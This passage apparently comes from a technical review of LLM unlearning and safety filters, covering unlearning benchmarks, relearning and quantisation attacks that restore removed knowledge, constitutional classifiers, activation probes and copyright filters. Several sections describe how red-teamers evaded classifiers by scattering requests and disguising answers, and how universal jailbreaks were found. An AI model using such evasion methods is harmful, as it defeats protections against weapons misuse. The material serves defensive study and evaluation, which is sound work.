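TOFU consists of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The tester fine-tunes a model on all of them, makes it unlearn 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the authors, and compares the result with a model fine-tuned only on the others. The comparison is clean because a model can only have learned about these authors from the fine-tuning. The original measure is how similar the two models are in the degree to which they favour right answers over wrong ones. But Yoon and colleagues found that several later papers drop the comparison and reward a model for failing to give the right answer.

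That change can produce absurd scores. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) presents a method that stops lowering a token's probability once the model is uncertain enough about it, and repairs damage to retained knowledge before each forgetting step. When used to remove knowledge of 1 per cent of the authors from a small Llama model, it scored 0.808 out of 1. A model that had never learned about those authors scored 0.655, though it should set the upper limit because it had nothing to forget. It lost points because the score penalises any overlap with the correct answer, and a plausible guess about an author's birthplace or genre will share some of its words.

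TOFU does reveal severe damage. When gradient ascent was used to make the model forget 5 per cent of the fictitious authors, its usefulness score fell to 0.008, compared with 0.599 for the retrained model. With NPO, the score was 0.454. A weakness of the test is that the model learns about the authors in a short fine-tuning run, whereas it may learn facts about a real celebrity from thousands of web pages during pretraining.

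MUSE uses real text: the Harry Potter books and 889 BBC news articles. It tests whether the model can still continue the text word for word or answer questions about it, and whether membership inference reveals that the text was in the training data. It also tests larger deletions and repeated deletion requests. For membership inference, it compares the model with a retrained one, but for copying and question answering it counts a lower score as better, even below the retrained model's score.

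The repeated requests are the most realistic part of the tests, since a company will not receive all its deletion requests on one day. In Toufikuzzaman and colleagues' tests on the news articles, an earlier method called PDU scored highest after one request, at 0.58, but fell to 0.02 after the second. BLADE stayed between 0.52 and 0.55 through four requests.

WMDP, the source of the biology scores above, also has questions on chemistry and cybersecurity. It does not correspond to any set of training records, so there is no model retrained without them to compare with. A model may score low because it lacks the knowledge or because its representations are scrambled.

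### Results on current models

Jin and colleagues compared REX with nine other methods on three recent open-weight models. The table shows some of the results for Qwen3.5, in per cent. Guessing scores 25 on the biology test. The last column shows the biology score after further training on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, from which the team had removed life-science material.

| Method | Biology (WMDP) | General knowledge (MMLU) | School maths | Biology after further training |
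|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2 | 82.4 | 85.8 | 84.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 25.0 | 28.1 | 0.0 | Not reported |
| NPO | 76.4 | 77.4 | 83.6 | 76.0 |
| RMU | 44.1 | 82.4 | 84.7 | 78.3 |
| REX | 32.4 | 77.2 | 83.3 | 42.8 |

Gradient ascent removed the biology knowledge by ruining the model. NPO hardly lowered the biology score, yet it lowered the general knowledge score by five points. RMU gave the best balance between removing biology knowledge and keeping general knowledge, but further training reversed most of its effect.

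Most of the general knowledge that the models lost under REX was in subjects close to the target. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15 per cent of the general knowledge test but accounted for 57 to 75 per cent of the decrease across the three models. The overall score fell by only four to six points, but this implies a fall of roughly 15 to 28 points on those ten subjects, which a medical student using such a model would notice. On Gemma 4, RMU removed about as much of the target knowledge as REX and did about as much damage to the ten subjects.

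Removing knowledge of one subject can also damage knowledge of others with no obvious connection to it. Models store many more facts than they have separate directions for, so the representations of unrelated people or companies can overlap. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, found that removing one name could degrade what the model knew about another. The model often still answers fluently, but wrongly. The usual check misses this because it covers only the names requested for removal. An attacker could choose legitimate-looking deletion requests to damage the model's knowledge of a target, so a provider that accepts requests from the public needs to test a list of important subjects after each batch of deletions.

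### How the knowledge comes back

Relearning is the return of supposedly removed knowledge after a little further training. The table shows that this can happen with no attacker and no biology in the training data. RMU's score on Intern-S2, another of the models, rose from 37.4 to 82.0 per cent, almost matching the original model's score.

REX did better on all three models, although its score on Intern-S2 still rose from 29.6 to 55.0 per cent. But the comparison favours REX, because Jin and colleagues kept the new experts in place during the further training, so that they would absorb any biology the model relearned, and deleted them afterwards. This shows that a developer can safely continue training before release, but not how much biology would return if someone downloaded the released model and trained it without those experts.

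When an attacker retrains a model on the forbidden subject, a tester has to separate recovered knowledge from newly taught knowledge. To do this, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger (2024) unlearned a set of facts, retrained the model on 80 per cent of them and tested it on the other 20 per cent. They chose the two groups so that one revealed as little as possible about the other. If the held-out facts come back, they must still have been in the weights. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading methods let over 88 per cent of the knowledge return in this kind of test.

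A model can also appear to resist relearning because it is broken. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) attacked 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The version unlearned with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy, while the versions that regained little after large changes had also lost their general abilities.

The choice of attack matters just as much. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), some models looked robust when the attacker trained only on retained material, but an attacker who also had some of the forget set recovered most of the forgotten content. One of the attacker's training settings recovered nothing from any model, and another badly damaged them all. A developer could report either result as a successful defence, so a sound test needs to include an attack known to work on another model.

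Removed knowledge can also be recovered without retraining. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tests whether removed answers reappear when many answers are sampled instead of only the most likely one. It also tests quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory. If unlearning changes a weight from 0.43 to 0.41, rounding to one decimal place turns both values into 0.4 and erases the change. Someone who quantises an open-weight model to run it on a laptop could therefore undo the unlearning by accident.

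### Whether the newer defences hold

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed why a model's outputs are weak evidence that knowledge has been removed. They trained a small model on English and Korean and another on English only, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were nearly identical. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the English-only model learned it. A model that started from random weights and was trained to imitate the English-only model learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did.

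This suggests a defence. The developer unlearns the knowledge and then distils the result, which means training a fresh model to imitate its outputs. The fresh model learns the behaviour without inheriting the hidden knowledge. To save computing, the team also tried a partial version that damages the old weights instead of starting afresh:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

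Here $N$ is random noise, β sets its scale and α sets how much of the old model to discard. Training then repairs the damaged model by having it imitate the unlearned one. On small language and arithmetic tasks, models produced with the strongest setting resisted relearning about as well as models retrained on perfectly filtered data, and used 60 to 80 per cent as much computing.

The result was weaker on a real model. With Google's Gemma 2 2B and the WMDP questions, the method slowed relearning, but general knowledge scores were 4.88 per cent lower, and other methods achieved a similar balance between the two. The team suspects that it trained too little, since it used only 0.015 per cent as much text as the original pretraining. That is plausible but untested, and the full experiment would be expensive.

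Xiao and colleagues looked for the cause of relearning in the geometry of the representations. These vary a lot along a few directions, which many texts share, and only slightly along thousands of others, called minor components. Unlearning mostly changes the shared directions, and training on almost any similar text changes them back. By a simplified calculation, the share of a change that $T$ steps of relearning reverse along direction $k$ is about

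$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction and $c$ is a constant. If an attack reverses 90 per cent of the change along one direction, it reverses only about 2 per cent along another with a hundredth of the variance. The team therefore removes the shared directions from the calculation before unlearning, so that the changes fall on the minor components.

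The original Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.0 per cent on a biology test. The best combination of methods lowered the score to 22.8 per cent, and Deeb and Roger's attack raised it only to 26.4 per cent. After plain RMU, the score was 26.7 per cent, and the attack raised it to 49.8 per cent. The new combination hardly reduced general knowledge, whereas RMU cut the general knowledge score from 65.1 to 45.5 per cent.

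Most of that improvement came from CIR, an older technique in the combination that filters the training updates. With CIR but without the focus on minor components, the score after the attack was 29.7 per cent. Without CIR, adding that focus to plain RMU lowered the score only from 49.8 to 48.7 per cent. The attacker trained on the remaining test facts rather than on a large collection of biology papers like the one O'Brien and colleagues used against filtered models. Xiao and colleagues leave quantisation and jailbreaks for later work.

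BLADE is not fully robust either. Its paper reports that it resists reworded questions and automated attacks on the prompt, but weakens when someone fine-tunes the model on the original data.

### One request: a false biography

If a chatbot falsely describes a dentist as a convicted fraudster and she asks the developer to delete the claim, the developer must first find its source. The claim may come from the training data, perhaps from an article about someone with the same name. The chatbot may have retrieved it from a web search or a stored note. Or the model may have generated it by combining common patterns, in which case there is no training example to remove, as *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) points out.

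If the model learned of the conviction from an article, retraining without that article would remove its influence, provided the developer found every copy. The new model might still generate a false claim about a different crime. If the original model fabricated the conviction, retraining on the same data could easily produce it again. Sharding would reduce the computation needed for retraining but wouldn't change either outcome.

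Gradient ascent or NPO would make the false sentences less probable. Neither supplies the correct facts, so the model might replace the false fraud conviction with a false malpractice suit. RMU would disrupt all the model's output about the dentist, including her correct address and opening hours, and might affect output about people with similar names. Methods that rely on removable parts of the network would not help, because nobody set aside a part for her.

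Model editing fits the request better. It overwrites a specific association, in this case replacing the conviction with her actual career, but the developer needs accurate information about her to do it. An output filter is quicker still and leaves the weights unchanged, but it would have to store her name and the accusation even though she requested deletion.

If the false claim is in a search index or a stored note, changing the model's weights may have no effect. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) stress that information can survive in document stores, caches and an assistant's memory after the model has changed, and can return from there. The developer has to delete it in each place and check again after later updates.

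A tester could ask about the dentist in many wordings and languages, sample many answers to each, and repeat the test after quantisation and harmless fine-tuning. If 3,000 answers contain no accusation, the rule of three puts the rate below 0.1 per cent for questions of that kind. That could still mean one false accusation for every thousand people who ask. The tester should also check that the model still answers correctly about other dentists and people with similar names.

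The developer can document which files it deleted and which data it used for retraining, and an auditor can check those records. But nobody can certify that no prompt will ever bring the accusation back, or show from the model's answers that its weights no longer contain it. The law is also unsettled on how far the right to erasure extends to a model's weights. The dentist's complaint is about what the chatbot tells people, so she needs a correction or a filter, tested regularly. If she were complaining that the developer used her data without consent, removing the data might be enough, even if the model could still guess things about her.

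### When to use it

Unlearning is most useful in a hosted model, where users cannot retrain the weights. Attackers can only use prompts, and RMU or a newer method leaves less knowledge for a jailbreak to recover. Unlearning can also be a temporary fix when a developer discovers a problem months before its next training run, as long as the developer also removes the material from that run's data. A company that already plans to distil a large model into a cheaper one can unlearn first at little extra cost, and may get better protection.

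Unlearning is much less reliable for open-weight models, because even harmless fine-tuning may restore the removed knowledge. There is stronger evidence for filtering the data before training, or for confining the knowledge during training to parts of the network that can be removed later. A developer that still relies on unlearning should try to reverse it by fine-tuning the exact version it plans to release on material from the forbidden subject, using several training settings, and should publish the scores from before and after this attack.

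Only retraining a model without particular records guarantees that they no longer influence its weights. A company that expects many deletion requests can do this each time it trains a new model. Until then, a filter can keep the material out of answers without risking damage to unrelated knowledge.

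## Filtering prompts and outputs for harmful content

A filter is separate from the model it protects, so a developer can add one, retrain it or make it stricter without changing the model's weights. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models stopped every attack in FAR.AI's comparison, both run classifiers on their hosted models. The newest filters need little computing power and block very few ordinary conversations. But skilled attackers can still get past them, and most of what the filters block is probably harmless.

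### Building a classifier from written rules

Anthropic's method, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe in detail, starts from a "constitution". This is a list of rules in ordinary language about what the model may and may not help with. For chemical weapons, the forbidden categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted ones include explaining school chemistry and listing common medicines. The permitted categories are essential for limiting over-refusal. The team turned the rules into a filter in five steps:

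1. A model without refusal training wrote requests in every category, permitted and forbidden, and then answered them. Another model removed any accidental refusals.
2. Software translated and reworded these examples and combined them with known types of jailbreak. An attacking model added new attacks.
3. The team mixed in a large pool of harmless conversations.
4. They fine-tuned two language models on all this material, one to score prompts and the other to score answers.
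5. They set a threshold for each classifier, above which the system blocks the text.

A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more honest users. The team tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on over-refusal. For example, refusals could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs.

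A chatbot displays its answer as it writes, so a check at the end would come too late. The answer classifier therefore gives a score $p_t$ at every token $t$, which estimates from the text so far how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. Training minimises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t, \quad \text{where } \ell_t = \begin{cases} -\log p_t & \text{if the full answer is harmful} \\ -\log(1-p_t) & \text{if it is harmless} \end{cases}$$

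plus a term that preserves the classifier's general grasp of language. As training goes on, the program gradually replaces $p_t$ with the highest score up to that point. In use, one score above the threshold ends the answer, so the highest score is the one that counts.

### The first public test

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype defence for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 183 took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 per report for getting the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the attackers spent 4,720 hours trying (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody found a universal jailbreak, defined as one that got answers to all ten questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. When the answers had to be about as detailed as the unprotected model's, the most successful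 attacker got answers to six questions across all attempts combined.

If a weapon needed ten separate steps, and an attacker had an independent 60 per cent chance of getting full details for each, they would get all ten only 0.6 per cent of the time. Sharma and colleagues use a similar calculation as an illustration. It overstates the filter's protection, because a real attacker could look up a missing step elsewhere. However, the grader probably overstated how much useful help the attackers got, because many of the best attempts reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, or produced very long answers that scored points through their length.

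The prototype's main weakness was that it refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product. The team then built a milder version for chemical weapons, with smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted subjects. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 per cent to under 5 per cent. It refused about 19 more of 5,000 sampled conversations than the model alone did, an increase of 0.38 percentage points, and added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. A version covering all four kinds of weapon refused about 1.74 per cent of traffic. People had spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype but had not specifically attacked the usable versions, so the test did not show that one filter could be both strong and usable.

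### Judging the answer together with its prompt

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's older design further in *Constitutional Classifiers++* and found that using separate classifiers for prompts and answers leaves a gap. Some attackers scattered the pieces of a harmful request through harmless material, so that the prompt classifier missed it. Others had the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only to someone who had the prompt, which the answer classifier did not receive.

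Disguises can also make the model's answers worse. The team measured this with two attacks that scattered the request and disguised the answer in a way that did not depend on the prompt. Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test fell from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent with one attack and 49.0 per cent with the other.

Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which scores the answer in the context of its prompt. It checks the prompt first, then scores the answer every few tokens as the model writes it. The team used their existing prompt classifier, which worked well without special training. But it was larger than the classifier that had been checking answers, so the whole filter needed 50 per cent more computation.

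### Using the expensive classifier only when needed

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, and a small classifier can clear them. In a cascade, a small classifier scores every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a larger, more accurate classifier, which makes the decision. If the small classifier costs $c_1$ per exchange, the larger one costs $c_2$, and a share $f$ goes on to the larger one, the average cost is

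$$c_1 + f\,c_2$$

In Anthropic's first cascade, the small classifier used a third as much compute as the larger one and passed on about 10 per cent of traffic to it. On average, the cascade therefore used 0.33 + 0.10, or 43 per cent, of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this reduced the filter's compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier.

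The small classifier needs a low threshold because any attack it misses never reaches the larger one. A low threshold is acceptable because false alarms at this stage only use some extra computing. Developers can also choose what the small classifier detects. Anthropic's detects jailbreak attempts, whereas Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-5 system first checked whether a conversation concerned biology. An attacker cannot get past a topic check by hiding a harmful purpose, but the check also sends every harmless conversation about biology on for closer inspection.

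OpenAI uses the same structure to monitor its own models for unauthorised actions during development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that read a model's activations at every token and pass possible problems to increasingly thorough automated investigators. This monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the work it covered. A cascade can therefore still need substantial computing, depending on how much the later checks do.

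### Probes on activations

In the part of Anthropic's cascade that runs on every exchange, the team later replaced the small classifier with a probe, which reads numbers that the main model has already computed while writing its answer. At each token $t$, the program joins the activations from all the model's layers into one long list, $a_t$. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

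$$z_t = w^\top a_t + b, \qquad p_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}}$$

Here $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant. This takes thousands of times less computation per token than running even a small language model as a classifier.

Scores from single tokens are erratic, so during training the program averages them over the latest 16 tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

Suppose one alarming word scores 8 and the 15 tokens before it score −4 each. On its own, the word would give a probability of harm of 99.97 per cent. The average across all 16 tokens is −3.25, which gives 3.7 per cent, so the answer continues. Sixteen tokens that each score 1 would give 73 per cent. In production, the software uses a running average in which older tokens gradually count for less, because this requires storing only one number.

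Another problem is that each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. Two conversations may open with the same harmless chemistry question before one turns to weapons. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50 per cent probability of harm throughout the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the penalty at each token in proportion to $e^{\bar z_t}$, so a token with an average score of 2 counts about 400 times as much as one at −4. The probe can then give the opening a low score with almost no penalty, but it is still penalised heavily for a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation.

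On about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, the probe did almost as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Combining the two worked better than using either alone or combining two ordinary classifiers. The scores of the probe and the classifier were less closely correlated than those of two ordinary classifiers, which fits the earlier evidence that layers add more protection when they work in different ways.

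The final system runs the probe on everything and sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the classifier. For those exchanges, the score is

$$0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier −4, the result is −0.7, so a confident classifier can overrule a moderately suspicious probe.

### What the attackers found

Anthropic paid outsiders to try to make all four designs answer eight questions about weapons. It counted an attack as a high-risk weakness if the attack got answers to more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gave.

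| Filter | High-risk weaknesses | Attack queries | Weaknesses per 1,000 queries | Relative computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

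If the oldest filter still added about 24 per cent to the cost of running the model, the newest would add less than 1 per cent.

The gain in robustness is less certain, because the attackers found so few weaknesses. If the newest filter were as weak as the oldest, a result at least this good would occur by chance about 15 per cent of the time. Across the three newer filters combined, attackers found eight weaknesses in 993,000 queries, and chance alone would produce a gap that large from the oldest filter less than 5 per cent of the time. So judging answers together with their prompts probably helps, but there is too little data to rank the three newer designs. Anthropic also changed four of the eight questions, the rewards and the protected model between campaigns. The rate per query also depends on how people attack, since a program that sends thousands of similar prompts lowers the rate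 without making the filter stronger.

The time taken to find an attack has similar limits as a measure. Four attacks on the oldest filter got answers to all eight questions in at least half the detail, and each took an average of 27 hours to find by the attackers' own estimates. The only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Nobody in the paid programme found such an attack on the newest filter in an estimated 1,736 hours, though its single high-risk weakness was found in 30 hours.

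Withstanding attacks by paid volunteers is weak evidence that a defence is secure. In the programme, no attack on the cascade of two classifiers drew answers to every question in detail similar to an unprotected model's. However, a footnote in the paper reports that expert attackers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. The newest filter was stronger on Anthropic's measures, but such experts could probably break it too, since the UK AI Security Institute has broken every system it has tested.

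The two figures behind the fall in flagged traffic reported by Cunningham and colleagues, 0.38 per cent and 0.05 per cent, are not directly comparable. The first is how much the 2025 filter for chemical weapons raised refusals on 5,000 conversations. The second covers all four kinds of weapon and comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 2025. On real traffic, Anthropic's own version of the older design refused 0.073 per cent, so the like-for-like fall is about a third. The newest filter also refused more than the cascade it replaced.

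### Why most flags are false alarms

Even a filter that flags only 0.05 per cent of traffic will mostly flag innocent people if attacks are rare. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are attacks. The filter flags 5,000 exchanges and catches 95 of the attacks, so the share of flags that are real is

$$\frac{95}{95 + 4{,}905} = 1.9\%$$

Catching all 100 attacks would raise the share of flags that are real attacks to only 2 per cent. If the filter still caught 95 attacks, the developer would have to cut false alarms from 4,905 to 95 for half the flags to be real.

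The developer's reasonable responses to a flag depend on how likely it is to be wrong. If that likelihood is 98 per cent, blocking the answer may still be justified when the danger is a biological weapon, because an innocent user loses one answer, but closing the account or telling the police would not be.

Several flags on one account are better evidence than a single flag. If each of an ordinary user's exchanges had an independent 0.05 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of three or more in 20 exchanges would be about one in seven million. But false alarms are concentrated among certain people. A toxicologist whose questions trigger the filter 5 per cent of the time has a 7.5 per cent chance of three or more flags in 20 exchanges. A rule that closes accounts after three flags would therefore close many toxicologists' accounts as well as attackers' accounts.

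### Classifiers that read the policy

A developer can run a much slower check on 5,000 flagged exchanges than on 10 million. One option is a reasoning model that receives a written policy with each piece of text, reasons through whether the text breaks the policy, and explains its verdict. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 as two open-weight models, works this way.

Anthropic's classifiers learn their rules in training, so changing a rule requires new examples and retraining. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the operator edits the policy and the next check uses the new version. A small company can write rules for its own product, such as a ban on cheating tools in a games forum, without collecting thousands of examples. The model's written reasons also help a human reviewer handle an appeal, though they may not faithfully describe how the model reached its decision.

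The flexibility makes each check slower and uses more computing, because the model has to read the policy and write out its reasoning every time. OpenAI acknowledged at the release that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate. Sharma and colleagues found something similar when they compared their trained classifiers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted to act as a filter. Even when it reasoned first or was given 32 examples, Sonnet stopped fewer attacks, refused more harmless conversations and cost more. It had no special training in applying policies, so gpt-oss-safeguard might have done better. For a fixed and dangerous subject with heavy traffic, a trained classifier is the better choice. A policy-reading model suits new rules, unusual cases and second opinions.

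### Accounts and verified access

A filter that scores one conversation at a time cannot detect an attacker who splits a project between several accounts. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out a system with wider reach. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, OpenAI combines four layers:

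- training that makes the model behave as its developers intend;
- limits on the files, tools and networks the model can reach;
- classifiers that block dangerous requests and actions;
- monitoring, followed by investigation and intervention.

For a public product, OpenAI relies mainly on the training, the classifiers and investigations after the event. In these investigations, AI agents and human reviewers look for users trying to misuse a model for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and they can combine evidence from several accounts. An investigation can take hours, so it cannot stop the first harmful answer, but it can find patterns that are not visible in any single exchange.

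Flagging a user can also change how the model itself responds. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says the company trained the model to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. Refusing more requests is milder than a ban, so it is better suited to flags that are often wrong.

OpenAI's jailbreak tests provide little evidence of how well the layers work together. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resists jailbreaks better than earlier models, but the tests exclude its production classifiers and so measure only one layer. Anthropic's tests measure a model and its filter together. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that outside parties also test the protections against misuse on OpenAI's most capable models.

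Verified access lets specialists make requests that the strictest filters block for everyone else. The developer first checks who a customer is and what they do, because the text of a dual-use request cannot show whether its purpose is legitimate. OpenAI runs one such programme for computer security, Daybreak, and offers a life-sciences model, Rosalind, to vetted researchers. Anthropic and Google also keep their most capable cyber configurations behind separate access tiers, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*.

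The strictest conditions apply to the security model that OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced on 5 November 2026. TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* says that a customer must belong to Daybreak Red, the highest tier, and get further approval for this model. The customer's staff must log in through a central company system with a second proof of identity. These login rules matter because a stolen account would give an attacker access to the less restricted model.

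Verification can also raise the share of flags that are real. If 4,000 of the 4,905 false alarms in the earlier example came from specialists who then moved to verified accounts, 95 of the remaining 1,000 flags would be real, or 9.5 per cent instead of 1.9 per cent.

### What filters cost legitimate users

A filter with a low average refusal rate can still often refuse people who ask about certain subjects. Sharma and colleagues found that their filter raised refusals more noticeably for chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic. Suppose half of the 5,000 flags fall on the 0.1 per cent of exchanges that concern toxic substances. The filter would then block a quarter of those exchanges, although the overall rate would still be 0.05 per cent.

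Filtering is hardest in computer security, because defenders and attackers do much of the same work. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that finding a flaw takes exactly the same reasoning as writing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. Defenders often need a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real or to check that a repair has fixed it. But Android Central reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* that, at launch, the model allowed defensive tasks such as code review and blocked the creation of exploits. A tester hired to break into a client's network could use the model to look for a weakness but not to demonstrate it. The tester's normal work may also look like an attack, which could lead to stricter refusals.

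O'Shei accepts that restricted access gives defenders a useful head start, but objects to who receives it. Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks have access to GPT-6 Cyber. The volunteers who maintain much of the free software that such companies depend on usually have no security budget or compliance department, and will have to deal with the flaws that other people find using models. The objection is serious because the head start may be short. Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models were only six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. To protect widely used software, an access programme would have to admit individual maintainers on the strength of their public work, even if they cannot meet the login rules for a large company.

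OpenAI replies that access will widen in stages. Before Astra's release, it said that advanced security work would open first to a group of testers and then to defenders through another tier, Daybreak Blue. OpenAI also says that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than earlier models, but it tested this with the filters off, so the claim does not answer the complaint about filters. Anthropic has been more direct, openly accepting this drawback for Claude Fable 5.1.

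### Signs that a filter is failing

The attacks a filter misses leave no flag, so a developer has to look for them. Checking random conversations is almost useless. In the example with 10 million exchanges, the filter missed five attacks, and a reviewer would have to read about 4.5 million of the exchanges for a 95 per cent chance of finding even one. It is far more efficient to send known attacks through the live system regularly and count how many get past. A developer can also watch for these signs:

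- Old jailbreaks work again after an update. OpenAI reruns attacks from earlier tests on new models to check for this.
- Text still reaches the user after the classifier has flagged it. In Anthropic's first public test, one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a software fault that let through up to 128 more tokens.
- The share of flagged traffic changes sharply although the users have not. A sudden fall may mean that part of the filter has stopped running or that a new disguise is spreading.
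- An account has many blocked requests, followed by long answers on the same subject that nothing interrupts.
- Answers contain ciphers or odd substitutions that make sense only next to the prompt.
- Scores on automated tests keep improving, but human attackers find weaknesses as quickly as before. Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers who rely only on synthetic tests can end up with a filter that fits those tests too closely.
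- Appeals come mostly from one profession, or specialists move their work to models with weaker safeguards.

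## Stopping copied text and personal data at the output

Checking whether a run of words appears in a protected work is simpler than judging whether a request is dangerous, and a computer with an index of the work can do it almost instantly. But changing a few words often gets a copy past the check. Personal data is harder to filter, because the same fact may be fine to tell one person and wrong to tell another.

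### Blocking exact matches

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a filter called MemFree that works while the model is writing:

1. Before anyone uses the model, a program goes through the protected text and adds every run of ten tokens to an index.
2. Each time the model proposes a token, the software looks up the run made of that token and the nine before it.
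3. If the run is in the index, the software sets the token's probability to zero, and the model picks another.

Each new token needs only one look-up, because the software has already checked the earlier runs of tokens. A simpler filter checks the finished answer and has the model try again if it finds a match. The retries can fail repeatedly when the model gives a memorised passage a very high probability.

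The index has to be small and fast enough to consult at every token. MemFree uses a Bloom filter, which is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add a run of tokens, the program feeds it to several hash functions, each of which turns it into a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a run, it computes the same positions. If any of the bits is 0, the run was never added. If all are 1, the run is probably in the index, though other runs may have set those bits by chance. With $n$ runs, $m$ bits and $k$ hash functions, the chance of such a false alarm is about

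$$\left(1-e^{-kn/m}\right)^k$$

With ten bits per run and seven hash functions, a filter for a billion runs of tokens takes up 1.25 gigabytes and has a false alarm rate of 0.8 per cent. Storing the runs themselves at four bytes per token would take 40 gigabytes. The filter never misses an indexed run, and a false alarm does little harm because the model only has to replace one token with its next choice.

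Ippolito and colleagues saved more space by indexing only runs that occurred more than once, since models memorise repeated text most. For the Pile, about 800 gigabytes of text, this reduced the filter from 40.5 to 1.6 gigabytes.

### One sentence and four outputs

Suppose a model has memorised this sentence from a novel: "At the end of the day, the lighthouse keeper counted his spoons twice, because the sea had already taken his forks." A filter blocks any run of eight words from the book.

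The model can write the first seven words. The filter then blocks "lighthouse", so the model writes "harbour" and returns to the memorised sentence. The same thing happens seven words later, when "tide" replaces "sea", and seven words after that, when "proud" replaces "fond". The result is "At the end of the day, the harbour keeper counted his spoons twice, because the tide had already taken his forks and was proud of sets." The filter has worked as designed, but 23 of the 26 words are still the novelist's.

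The table compares this filter with a stricter one that blocks runs of six words, when both check finished text. The paraphrase is "Every evening the old man checked his cutlery again, since the waves had stolen some and liked a full collection." The last output, "At the end of the day, we were all tired," shares only a stock phrase with the novel.

| Output | Eight-word filter | Six-word filter | Might it infringe? |
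|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copy | Catches it | Catches it | Yes, especially as part of a longer copy |
| Three words changed | Misses it | Catches it | Yes, for the same reason |
| Paraphrase | Misses it | Misses it | Unlikely for one sentence, possible for a whole chapter |
| Common phrase | Lets it through | Blocks it by mistake | No |

The first two outputs carry about the same legal risk because infringement does not require an identical copy, though *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) notes that American courts test for substantial similarity in different ways. The paraphrase carries less risk because it mostly takes the idea, which copyright does not protect. The risk also depends on the kind of work. According to *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026), only verbatim or nearly verbatim copying infringes a mainly factual text, while copyright protects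 expressive works much more broadly. Retelling a novel scene by scene may therefore infringe, even though paraphrasing a bus timetable does not.

Cohen explains that a copyright holder must also show that the alleged copier had access to the original. A filter cannot determine this, so it treats coincidental matches as copies.

Ippolito and colleagues found that counting near copies as well as exact ones as much as doubled the share of test passages that an unfiltered model had memorised. Turning on MemFree usually made outputs less like the original, but some stayed very close because the filter had changed only about one token in ten. In 0.16 per cent of cases, the filter made the output noticeably more like the original, because the model's second choice led it back to the memorised text.

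### Filters in commercial products

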